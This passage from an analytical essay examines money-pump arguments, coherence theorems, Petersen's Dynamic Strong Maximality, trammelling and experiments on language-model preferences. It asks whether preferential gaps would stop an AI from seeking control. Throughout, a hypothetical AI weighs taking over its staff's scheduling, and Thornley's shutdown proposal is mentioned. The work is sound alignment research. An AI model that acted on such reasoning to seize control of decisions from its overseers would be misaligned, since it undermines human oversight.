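Future-Choice Independence is harder to accept. Suppose the AI breaks every tie in favor of N and knows that it does. If it accepts the first swap in the Single-Souring Money Pump, it will end up with N, which it doesn't consider worse than K. Gustafsson's argument still implies that the swap is irrational. He replies that the argument makes no assumption about what the AI expects to choose later. He suspects that people find the verdict puzzling because they tacitly assume it would be irrational for the AI to break its tie-breaking rule, and that assumption contradicts Decision-Tree Separability. But he grants that an agent's beliefs about its later choices can affect what it is rational to do now. If so, an AI with excellent evidence that it will stop at N seems to have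 a good reason to make the swap.

### Refusing anything worse than what one turned down

Most of the debate about AI concerns Decision-Tree Separability. In the online forum post *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes that an agent never choose an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. This policy conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, an AI with this policy may swap K for N. It has then turned down K, so it refuses K− and keeps N. In the Precaution Money Pump, an AI that declines N at offer 3 will refuse N− at offer 4 and keep K, so declining N is no longer risky. It also refuses K−− at offer 2, having turned down K−. Moving on from offer 1 therefore leads to N or K. Neither is worse than K− and one is better, so the AI has no reason to pay. (The policy alone doesn't forbid K− at offer 1, because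 the AI has not yet turned anything down. It must also foresee how it will apply the policy later.)

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to choose against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance and that it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C. The policy could force it to choose against a preference only if the agent prefers B to C but the policy rules out B for being worse than A. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. But an agent that foresaw that both remaining options were worse than A would have taken A. The same reasoning extends to longer series of offers. Sami Petersen has since developed a more general choice rule for agents with gaps.

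The policy requires the AI to remember what it has turned down. If the developers delete its record after it swaps K for N, it may accept K− at the next offer.

### Whether the lost option still matters

Gustafsson had already considered this policy in his book, where he calls it the Conservative Approach. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He treats this as the mildest of six ways of being resolute. Others require the agent to act against its preferences, change them, or make itself unable to depart from the plan.

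His objection concerns the moment of choice. Suppose the AI plans to decline every offer and keep K, and it has reached offer 4. When it made the plan, it had no preference between K and N−, but it had a reason not to aim for N− because it could have had N instead. At offer 4, N is no longer available, so that reason no longer applies and taking N− doesn't seem irrational. Gustafsson makes the same point about the two-swap pump in an online reply to Thornley. He argues that K− is not worse than anything the AI can still choose, and that the fact that it could once have had K "should not concern" it.

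This is a reasonable objection to treating Thornley's policy as a requirement of rationality. Refusing K− only because K was once available does look like caring about a sunk cost. But *Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that the Conservative Approach conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if rationality *requires* that approach. An AI could follow the policy out of habit. Separability would then permit the AI to accept K−, but the AI would never do so and would lose nothing. Developers who want to know whether an AI will be exploited should care more about what it will do than about what rationality permits.

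### Does such an AI act as if its preferences were complete?

Critics of Thornley's policy doubt that it preserves the gap. Once the AI has turned down K, it will always choose N over K−, and the critics see little difference between adopting that rule and coming to prefer N to K−. If there is no difference, the AI escapes the pump by changing its preferences. Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to do this, its original preferences still look irrational.

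If a preference is only a pattern of reliable choice, the critics are right about this one pair. Thornley suggests that a preference can also involve wanting a greater chance of the better option. Suppose the AI has turned down K and the staff now offer it lotteries between N and K−. An AI that had come to prefer N to K− would always want the lottery with the highest chance of N. Thornley's policy rules out only lotteries that are worse than K. The AI must therefore refuse any lottery whose chance of N is one in seven or less, because it scores no higher than K on u1 and lower than K on u2. But it may still choose a 50 per cent chance of N over a 90 per cent chance. It could then end up with K−, but this isn't a sure loss, because the AI didn't consider the gamble worse than K.

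The AI's constraints also depend on its history. A copy that has never turned down K may choose K− over N, which a complete ranking with N strictly above K− would rule out. Over a long series of choices, the constraints may accumulate until the AI behaves much like an agent with complete preferences. But this would happen gradually and depend on the offers the AI happened to receive, whereas Gustafsson's argument is supposed to show that the AI should have had complete preferences from the start.

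### What the cited theorems prove

Writers on AI safety have often used a shorter argument. They claim that certain "coherence theorems" show that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue *dominated strategies*, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They conclude that advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximizer, because it won't pursue such strategies. Thornley objects that no such theorem exists and examines the theorems usually cited.

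| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't rule out gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if expected utility represents them | It assumes completeness and doesn't mention losses |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem | Similar representations from other axioms | They don't mention losses either |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
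| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no circumstance | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

One commenter on the post *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" and wanted a more compelling argument against completeness. Another critic offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on moving from any possible world to any other, and nobody can lead it around a loop in which it pays out more than it receives. If it would pay to move from world A to world B, and from B to C, then it would not pay to move from C to A. This theorem does link avoidable losses to the structure of preferences. But an agent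 with a price for every move has no gaps in its preferences, so the theorem can't show that gaps lead to avoidable losses.

Another proposal was to use a money pump to argue that preferences must be complete, and then apply the complete class theorem. Whenever the agent has no preference between two goods, the exploiter swaps them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle of trades that leaves the agent worse off. This is the general form of the Single-Souring Money Pump, and Thornley's policy blocks it for an agent that knows the offers in advance.

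The dispute is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. Summaries of theorems often leave out assumptions, and a reader may take the term to include results that assume completeness. Both sides can accept that the complete class theorem applies if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley seems right that this doesn't show why an AI should have complete preferences.

### From irrational to unlikely

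Even if Gustafsson has shown that preferential gaps are irrational, it doesn't follow that advanced AI will lack them. Under his principle of Preferential Invulnerability, any possible money pump counts against an agent's preferences, however unlikely it is, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on luck. In discussing cyclic preferences, he says his argument isn't meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects. A prediction that advanced AI will lack gaps needs evidence that gaps are likely to have bad effects.

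Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the prediction that AI will avoid exploitation. The argument for it is that developers under competitive pressure, and AI systems themselves, will work hard to make AI capable, and in doing so will remove weaknesses that others could exploit. Bales doubts that they will remove all of them. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if each member's preferences are transitive. The risk of being money-pumped apparently costs companies too little to make them change.

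He thinks immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. An AI gains nothing from being safe against purely hypothetical offers. To pump the laboratory AI, someone would have to know where the gaps in its preferences are, want to exploit them, and be able to offer it control of the schedule. Such a person might find it easier to give the AI false information, and complete preferences would not protect against that.

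Immunity to money pumps also has drawbacks. The effort could go into making the AI better at something else, and an agent with a detailed picture of the world can't feasibly compute the expected utility of every act. Bales adds that an AI designing a successor may not want to correct the successor's preferences, using circular preferences as his example. The same point applies to preferential gaps. If the laboratory AI built a successor that preferred N to K, the successor would pay fees to get N, which the original AI sees no reason to do.

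Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximization, mainly in situations they are likely to meet. This seems roughly right for the laboratory AI. If its staff often made offers like the ones above, training might well lead it to stop paying fees, either by closing the gap or by giving it something like Thornley's policy. Bales is less skeptical of the completeness pump than Thornley is. He uses "preference" for a disposition to choose and suspects that the pump succeeds when the aim is to model an AI's behavior, though he doesn't defend this in detail.

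Even if AIs do come to have complete preferences, that would tell developers little about whether they will seek control. Bales points out that any behavior can be modeled as maximizing some expected utility. A utility function can assign 1 to following an approved plan and 0 to everything else, and an AI that maximized it would have complete preferences and never want control of the schedule. A chess program can likewise pursue victory with superhuman skill while considering only legal moves. To expect an AI with complete preferences to seek control, we would need evidence about what its training rewards. For example, developers may find it easier to score an AI's results than its conduct, which could favor preferences about results. That concern is serious, but it does not depend on money-pump arguments.

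### Offers the agent did not foresee

A money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Gustafsson makes this a condition because it isn't necessarily irrational to lose to someone who knows more than you do.

An AI that is unaware of N can't reason backwards through offers that include it. Suppose it pays a fee to lock in K for a year, and the next day the staff reveal a version of N that it strictly prefers to K. It may regret the fee, but an AI with a complete ranking of every option it had thought of could have made the same mistake, because it too would have been unaware of N.

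If the AI knows about N but not about later offers, Thornley's policy still gives some protection, because an AI that has swapped K for N can refuse an unexpected offer of K−. But his proof that the policy never conflicts with a strict preference no longer applies. Suppose the AI turns down K because it expects to get N, and the staff then withdraw N and offer only K− and K−−. Both are worse than K, so the policy rules out both. A workable version would need an exception that lets the AI take K−, the better of the two.

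The argument also applies only to gaps, and on Gustafsson's account of preference, two options the AI has never compared don't necessarily form a gap. The developers would first have to find out whether the AI ranks N and K once it compares them. If it doesn't, and it later closes the gap to avoid a money pump, ranking either option higher would stop the staff from collecting their fee. The threat of a money pump therefore gives the developers no reason to expect one ranking rather than the other.

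## Whether gaps survive planning, bargaining and new options

An agent with gaps can lose by refusing offers as well as by accepting them. Suppose the laboratory AI follows approved plans (K), and the staff offer to swap K for its own scheduling (N). If it accepts, they will offer to swap N for K+, which is K with one more point of results. The AI prefers K+ to K and has a gap between N and each of them. If it turns down N because it doesn't prefer N to K, it keeps K and is never offered K+.

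The AI researcher John Wentworth used to picture an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and which makes a trade only if every member prefers it. The laboratory AI's committee has two members, one for each utility function from Aumann's setting. K scores 3.6 on u1 and 8.4 on u2, K+ scores 4.4 and 8.6, and N scores 8.4 and 3.6. The second member vetoes swapping K for N, and the first would veto swapping N for K+. Both prefer K+ to K, but their vetoes block the route from K through N to K+, so they stay at K. Wentworth at first saw nothing wrong with a committee that kept whatever it had, much as Bewley's inertial agent does.

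### A contract between the members

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) gave up this view in *Why Not Subagents?* after an argument from Nate Soares. In their example, John and David share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John would veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which John agrees to allow the first switch and David the second. Together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gaps.

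The contract can hurt one member if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery, held when the members sign, to determine which vetoes they give up. The chances are set so that the members expect to end up with anchovy as often as before. The only expected change is then from mushroom to pepperoni, which both members want.

The laboratory committee could sign a similar contract. Suppose that in 40 out of 100 weeks, the AI starts with K and is offered N, and in the other 60 it starts with N and is offered K+.

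| Contract | Weeks with K | Weeks with N | Weeks with K+ | Average u1 | Average u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0 | 6.48 | 5.52 |
| Both members give up their vetoes | 0 | 40 | 60 | 6.00 | 6.60 |
| The second member gives up its veto, and the first does so with a chance of two thirds | 0 | 60 | 40 | 6.80 | 5.60 |

The first member would refuse the contract in the middle row because its average falls from 6.48 to 6.00. Both members gain from the contract in the last row, though its figures are averages over the draw. There is a one in three chance that the first member keeps its veto, in which case the AI does its own scheduling in all 100 weeks.

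Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract exists whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a gap between some C and each of them, the pattern that the sweetening test detects. They consider preferences with this pattern unstable because the agent has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones. If the pattern is absent, they treat unranked options as tied, much as Eliaz and Ok's regularity condition does, and a single utility function then represents the preferences.

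The argument is presented as a sketch, with several acknowledged problems. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They might also want to accept a worse pizza for its resale value, or disagree about which offers are likely. One commenter added that the argument requires reversible trades that come up repeatedly, which rules out many important choices.

### An agent that plans instead of bargaining

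A single agent with gaps need not contain any bargainers. Petersen (2023) distinguishes a group of several agents from one agent with incomplete preferences, both in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and in the discussion below it. If the single agent were treated as a committee, its members would not be well defined. The AI's preferences among K, K+ and N have five completions, since N can go above both versions of K, level with either, between them or below both. A committee of five with one completion each would have the same preferences as a committee of two.

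This reply doesn't refute the argument, because a single agent can want what the contract provides. In the laboratory example, the outcome in the last row scores higher on both functions than the outcome in the first row, so the AI strictly prefers it. The AI would therefore have a reason to commit itself in advance if it could, whether or not it has parts that bargain with each other.

Thornley's reply in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* is stronger. The agent gets stuck only because it considers one trade at a time. Suppose it instead compares whole sequences of trades and rejects any sequence when another available one is better on some of its utility functions and worse on none. Then it will trade K for N whenever it knows that K+ comes next, so it needs no contract.

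Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose that after accepting N, the AI is offered K+ only half the time, and would take it. Accepting N then has an expected score of 6.4 on u1 and 6.1 on u2. K scores lower on u1 and higher on u2, so the AI does nothing wrong by keeping K.

A designer who can plan might still want to complete the preferences of an AI that can't. Thornley showed that whether this helps depends on which offers are likely. Suppose the AI will choose between K and N, and two surprises are equally likely: N would lead to K+, an improvement on K, or K would lead to N+, an improvement on N. If the AI takes K with probability p, it misses the improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always 0.5. Fixing the AI's choice can reduce this chance only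 if one surprise is more likely than the other.

Thornley conceded that an agent following his rule has no objection to completing its preferences, since it loses nothing by doing so. He described this as an unsolved problem.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, turns this kind of planning into a formal procedure. At each point, the agent does the following:

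1. It lists the plans it could still carry out.
2. It strikes out every plan to which it prefers another on the list, and then any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has struck out.
3. If some of the remaining plans would have survived step 2 at the very start and others would not, it strikes out the others.
4. It picks any plan that is left.

The second step is Strong Maximality, a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). It gives the same results as ordinary maximality when preferences are transitive, but Bradley wanted a rule that also works without transitivity. Bradley proved that the rule always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference.

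The third step blocks the pump in which the AI swaps K for N and then N for K−. After the first swap, N and K− both survive step 2. At the start, however, K would have eliminated K−, and nothing would have eliminated N, so the AI keeps N. Thornley's policy gives the same result, but it needed an exception for cases where every remaining option is worse than something the agent turned down. Petersen's rule needs no such exception, because step 3 applies only if at least one remaining plan would have survived at the start.

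With the sweetened offer, K+ eliminates K, so the AI accepts the swap for N. It may then stay with N or go on to K+. In the Precaution Money Pump, it declines to pay and ends up with K or N.

Under certainty, the agent knows every offer it will receive. Petersen proves that any plan the rule permits at the start remains permissible as the agent carries it out, and that the rule never later permits a plan it would have excluded at the start. The agent therefore never carries out a dominated plan, even if it reconsiders at every step.

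Chance events require further assumptions:

- A plan specifies a choice for everything that might happen, and the agent evaluates it by its expected value on each of its utility functions.
- The agent's preferences among plans don't change along the way.
- The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

The final assumption is unnecessary if the agent works backwards from the last choice. The result then covers cases in which someone predicts the agent's plan and acts on the prediction. Working backwards with Bradley's rule alone can still lead to dominated plans, because the agent compares only the options available at each point.

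Petersen also assumes that the agent assigns a single probability to each event. His proofs therefore cover gaps that come from unsettled tastes but not gaps that come from unsettled beliefs, which Bewley studied.

According to the post, a later paper states these results precisely, and most of the post has not been updated to match it. PhilPeople lists that paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract, the paper covers incomplete but transitive preferences, whereas much of the post allows some failures of transitivity. The laboratory AI's preferences are transitive, so they fit either version.

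### Gaps in the plan and gaps in the behavior

An agent can avoid dominated plans and still come to act as if it had no gaps. This worry is about trammelling, which Petersen defines as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice. It matters for Thornley's proposal to make AI agents accept being shut down, because that proposal depends on gaps that last.

Suppose the laboratory AI chooses between K and N+ in the first week and between K+ and N in the second, where N+ is N with one more point of results. It knows both offers in advance and cares about its total scores.

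| First week | Second week | Total u1 | Total u2 | Does the rule permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | K+ | 8.0 | 17.0 | Yes |
| K | N | 12.0 | 12.0 | No |
| N+ | K+ | 13.6 | 12.4 | Yes |
| N+ | N | 17.6 | 7.4 | Yes |

Taking K and then N is worse on both functions than taking N+ and then K+. So if the AI takes K in the first week, it has to take K+ in the second. Someone who watched only AIs that started with K would always see them choose K+ over N.

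In a part of the post they wrote together, Petersen and Eric Chen deny that this is trammelling. They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an onlooker can tell which one it will reach, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. Likewise, the laboratory AI chooses among whole plans. Three were permissible at the start, and the one that the table excludes was never permissible.

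Wentworth replied that this "just frontloads all the trammelling". The agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Developers who care about what the agent does gain little from the fact that it could have picked a different plan.

He has a point, and it becomes stronger as the agent plans further ahead. Suppose the AI chooses between a version of K and a version of N in each of ten weeks, which gives 1,024 possible sequences. Choosing N gains points on u1 and loses points on u2, at a rate that differs from week to week. If the AI cares about totals and can use random numbers, every undominated plan maximises some weighted average of u1 and u2. Only 11 sequences do this, one for each possible number of weeks with N, because the AI has to choose N in the weeks where it gains the most on u1 for each point lost on u2. It may also randomise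 between neighbouring sequences, but these differ in only one week. Whichever of these plans it picks, it will act almost exactly like an agent with a fixed weighting.

Petersen could accept all this and still say that the gap exists before the AI picks a plan. The AI has no preference among the 11 sequences, which run from K every week to N every week. Adopting one of them doesn't show that the AI preferred it to the others, just as a single pick from a menu doesn't show a preference.

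The discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* narrowed the disagreement. Wentworth asked whether a capable agent with many opportunities to trade would still refuse to spend resources on moving across a gap in either direction. Another commenter raised a case like being offered N and then K+. Petersen pointed out that the AI may still end up with either N or K+. But it isn't free to keep K, so it reliably takes over the schedule for a while, even though it has no preference between N and K. This gives developers reason to worry if they were counting on the gap to keep the AI from seeking control.

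A gap can therefore survive planning in the sense that it still affects which plans the agent is willing to adopt, but it is largely invisible once the agent has adopted one. Both facts matter to the laboratory developers, who can't predict the AI's plan from its preferences before the first week but can predict most of what it will do from the plan afterwards. Petersen and Chen argue that trammelling never occurs when the agent knows its possible offers. Their argument relies on this account of plans, not on a separate theorem, so someone who defines trammelling by behavior can reject it.

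### Options that appear without warning

An AI can't plan for offers that have never occurred to it. Petersen considers an agent that believes an outcome is final and then discovers that it leads to another choice. The agent's original plan has no instruction for this choice, though it could have included one if the agent had merely thought the choice unlikely.

Petersen proves that a discovery causes no trammelling if it leaves the available outcomes the same and chance plays no part. Suppose the AI picks N, believing the choice to be permanent, and the staff then let it reconsider. K and N were both permissible at the start and still are, so it may stay with N or go back to K.

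The AI can regret an earlier choice when new outcomes appear, for instance if it keeps K for good and then learns that N would have led to K+. Complete preferences would not prevent this regret, just as they would not prevent it when a money-pumped agent receives offers it did not foresee.

Trammelling becomes possible when a new option is worse than something the agent has already turned down. Petersen extends the rule to these cases by applying step 3 to one large tree, which joins the original choices to the new ones. The agent asks which of its current options it would have found permissible if it had known about all of them from the start. (The extended rule ignores whatever might have followed from the options it turned down, since the agent can no longer reach them.)

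To see how this works, suppose that N has never occurred to the AI when it makes its first choice. It knows about two other arrangements that it has not tried:

- **M**: the AI does the scheduling and sends the staff a daily report. M scores 10 on results and 3 on deference, so it is slightly better than N, which scores 10 and 2.
- **J**: the AI and the staff draw up the schedule together. J scores 7 on both.

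The AI has a gap between each pair of K, M and J, and between K+ and each of M and J. After the first choice, the staff unexpectedly offer N. If the AI chose J, they also end the joint schedule, so it has to choose between K and N.

| What the AI could choose first | What it chose | What it may do when N appears |
|---|---|---|
| Only K | K | Keep K or take N |
| K or M | K | Keep K |
| K+ or J | J | Take N |
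| K+, M or J | J | Take K or N |

In the second row, the AI turned down M, which is better than N. Only K would have been permissible from the start, so the AI keeps it. In the third row, the AI turned down K+, which is better than K. Only N would have been permissible from the start, so the AI takes it. In the last row, the AI has turned down something better than each of K and N. Neither has an advantage, so the AI may again choose either.

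All four AIs have the same gap between K and N, but one always keeps K and another always takes N. To predict what the AI will do, the developers would need to know what it has turned down as well as what it has chosen. The last row also shows that turning down another option can remove a constraint rather than add one.

Sweetening N can distinguish a trammelled AI from one whose earlier choice has replaced the gap with a preference. If N's results rise from 10 to 11, N scores 9.2 on u1 and 3.8 on u2. M scores 8.6 and 4.4, so it is now better than N only on u2, and the AI in the second row may once again take either K or N. An AI that had come to prefer K would still take K, unless its preference was very slight.

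### How far trammelling can go

Petersen proves two limits on trammelling under unawareness, both assuming that preferences are transitive and that chance plays no part. The first is that the agent always remains free to choose among options it doesn't rank against each other, provided that it prefers no possible option to any of them. This is because such options can't be worse than anything the agent has turned down.

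The second limit applies if the options fall into groups where the agent can compare any two options in the same group, but none from different groups. Suppose an AI compares laboratory plans only if they score the same on deference, and then prefers the plan with better results. If the possible deference scores are 2, 6 and 10, its options form three groups. Turning down a plan can rule out worse plans from the same group. But the AI always remains free to choose among the best plans from the three groups, however many new options appear.

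In general, at least as many options always stay free as there are groups. The post sometimes calls this an upper limit on trammelling, but the proof establishes a minimum number of untrammelled options. With two groups of a thousand options each, it guarantees freedom between only two of the two thousand.

The theorem doesn't apply to the laboratory AI with its original two functions, because its options don't form separate groups. The AI prefers a version of N that scores 34 on results to both K and the ordinary N. If comparable options had to share a group, K and the ordinary N would be in the same one, but the AI can't compare them. The same problem arises whenever a large enough improvement would settle a choice that a small one leaves open. So the theorem doesn't cover the career choices in Raz's and Chang's examples if a huge salary would make law the better choice. It suits agents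 that won't trade between groups, however much an option is improved.

The other limit does apply to the laboratory AI, but it may not help with K and N. If the AI can conceive of a plan that scores 10 on both results and deference, it prefers that plan to K and to N, and neither has the guarantee. Whether it is free to choose between them then depends on its history, as in the table.

### What remains unproved

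Petersen left out cases that combine unawareness with chance events, for lack of time. He suspects that they would not change the main conclusions, but he has no proof. These cases are probably the most common in practice, because when the staff offer the laboratory AI a kind of control it has never thought of, it will usually also be unsure how the experiments will turn out. Petersen also gives no complete theory of choice under unawareness, and notes that nobody has a satisfactory one even for agents with complete preferences.

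The proofs also assume that the discovery doesn't change the agent's existing preferences. An AI that learns about N might change its mind about how much deference to the staff is worth, just as agents in Steele and Stefánsson's examples change their view of old possibilities when they learn of new ones. If it then took N, the developers couldn't attribute the choice to the options it had turned down earlier.

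They also assume that the agent's preferences and gaps already cover every outcome it might later discover, and they work out from these which choices its history permits. But the developers don't yet know what attitude the AI will have to N once it has understood the offer. If it turns out to prefer N to K, no gap needs to survive.

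## What language models' choices show about gaps

The proofs about planning assume an agent whose gaps are already known, but with a real AI system, researchers have to find them first. Most of the evidence so far comes from asking large language models which of two described outcomes they prefer, and in nearly all of these experiments the model has to pick one.

### Five hundred outcomes and two letters

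In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question labeled the two outcomes A and B, and the model had to reply with one letter. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and repeated it with the outcomes swapped, to measure the percentage of replies that chose each outcome.

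They then fitted a utility function to the percentages. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals one half when the two averages are the same and approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other. The variances allow some outcomes to produce noisier choices than others.

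Larger models gave more decisive answers. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three randomly drawn outcomes was below 1 per cent. As models grew, the fitted utilities more accurately predicted comparisons left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.1, and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average.

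Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness across different orders and wordings as a proxy for completeness. This is an odd proxy because complete preferences can include indifference. A model that is indifferent between a kayak and a horse has complete preferences about them but lowers the decisiveness score, while a model with a gap between the two would raise the score if it always chose the horse. They do concede that decisive answers might be "merely random arrangements".

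### When a model always answers "A"

Even the strongest models were undecided on some pairs of outcomes, and they often gave the same letter regardless of the order in which the outcomes appeared. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no other. In support, they show that the fitted utilities predict a model's other choices better when such pairs are counted as 50–50 splits.

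In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money, and the options are then swapped. It chose the car over $1,000, and it chose $10,000 over the car in both orders. At $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders, which meant choosing the car in one and the money in the other.

These answers show that the model was responding to the options and not just to the letters. They don't show that it was indifferent at $3,000, because a model with a gap between the car and every sum from $2,000 to $8,000 would have given the same six answers. A sweetening test, with the car against $3,100, could separate the two explanations, but the steps in the example are too large for that. Each one more than triples the sum on offer or cuts it to a third.

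The prompt also gives the model no way to decline. When Mazeika and colleagues define their terms, they describe preferential gaps as missing links in a graph of preferences, but a model that must answer with a letter can't indicate that a link is missing.

Nor does a well-fitting utility function rule out gaps, because a large variance can do the work of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a horse has an average utility of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Three sums of money have averages of 0, 0.7 and 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. The formula then gives these chances:

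| Comparison | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Largest sum or middle sum | 98% |
| Largest sum or horse | 60% |
| Middle sum or horse | 54% |
| Smallest sum or horse | 40% |

This model clearly prefers more money to less, but more money hardly changes how often it picks the horse. A model with a gap and a roughly random tie-breaker would behave much the same. The accuracy score wouldn't reveal the problem, because Mazeika and colleagues score each prediction only on which option the model picked more often, so 54 per cent counts the same as 98.

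### One noisy ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ask whether a single ranking plus noise can explain such choices. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models compared city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and pedestrians whom a runaway car might hit. They showed each model every pair in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

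The test uses a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. GPT-OSS 20B violated this badly in one case. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

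A model that chose from one ranking with some noise would produce some violations by chance. Nearly every combination of model and task had significantly more violations than the estimate for such a model. The excess remained when wording and order were held fixed, so changes in wording or order don't explain it.

Gaps would produce such violations. Suppose the laboratory AI flips a coin between following approved plans (K) and either version of its own scheduling (N or the slightly better N+). It fails the test because it always takes N+ over N but takes K over N only half the time. Many agents without gaps would also fail, such as one whose choices are noisier for some options than for others. The choices involving the imaginary horse also break the rule. The largest sum beats the middle one 98 per cent of the time and the middle one narrowly beats the horse, but the largest sum beats the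 horse only 60 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues therefore reject a single ranking with equally noisy options, a narrower model than the utility model Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

Their own explanation is that a model contains several rankings and draws one each time it answers. Three consistent rankings are enough to create a cycle. If a model is equally likely to use A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, it picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. In their formal version, the model draws a ranking k with probability π_k. It then either chooses by that ranking with some noise or flips a fair coin, which represents questions it can't decide.

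The effective number of rankings is exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), where π_k is the proportion of the time that ranking k is used. Two rankings used equally often give a value of 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97 |
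| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The figure for human answers to the moral dilemmas was 2.57. The highest figures in the table need some caution because the procedure allowed at most five rankings and, in trials on artificial data, recovered five less reliably than four. Four of the 28 fits also converged poorly. Still, in most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

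The factual results are a reason not to read plural values into these numbers. Cities have definite populations, yet describing OLMo 3 7B's choices about them took nearly five rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and think the moral rankings are different, because several of those represent recognizable outlooks, such as protecting the vulnerable. The number of rankings alone doesn't show whether a model has several outlooks or is mistaken in several ways. Gemma 4 31B poses another problem for them, because its moral choices fail the single-ranking test but fitting the mixture yields only one ranking, so something else must be causing the inconsistency.

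A model that draws one ranking per answer also differs from an agent with a multi-utility representation, which has a preference only when every function agrees. The model has a complete preference each time it answers, and looks undecided only when its answers are taken together. Pairwise choices can hide this difference. If the laboratory AI draws u1 six times in ten and u2 otherwise, it picks N over K 60 per cent of the time and N+ over K exactly as often, so on the sweetening test it would look the same as an AI with a gap.

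Offering three options at once could distinguish an AI with a gap from one that draws one function per answer. The compromise between N and K scores 5 on both functions, so it is second best on each. An AI that draws one function per answer never picks the compromise when N and K are both available, except by mistake. Maximality permits an AI with a gap to pick it, at least if the AI can't flip a coin between N and K instead. The experiments offered only pairs, so they don't rule out either possibility.

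### Making one option gradually better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the closest thing to a sweetening test on language models. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Models then chose between each of the seven versions and the same 30 unrelated statements, ten times in each order. A model passed if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

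When choosing between two versions of the same outcome, models picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. They did much worse on comparisons with the unrelated statements, where the average pass rate over 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. Pass rates ranged from 10.1 per cent for GLM-4.5 Base, a model with no training beyond its initial stage, to 80.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised its pass rate from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent.

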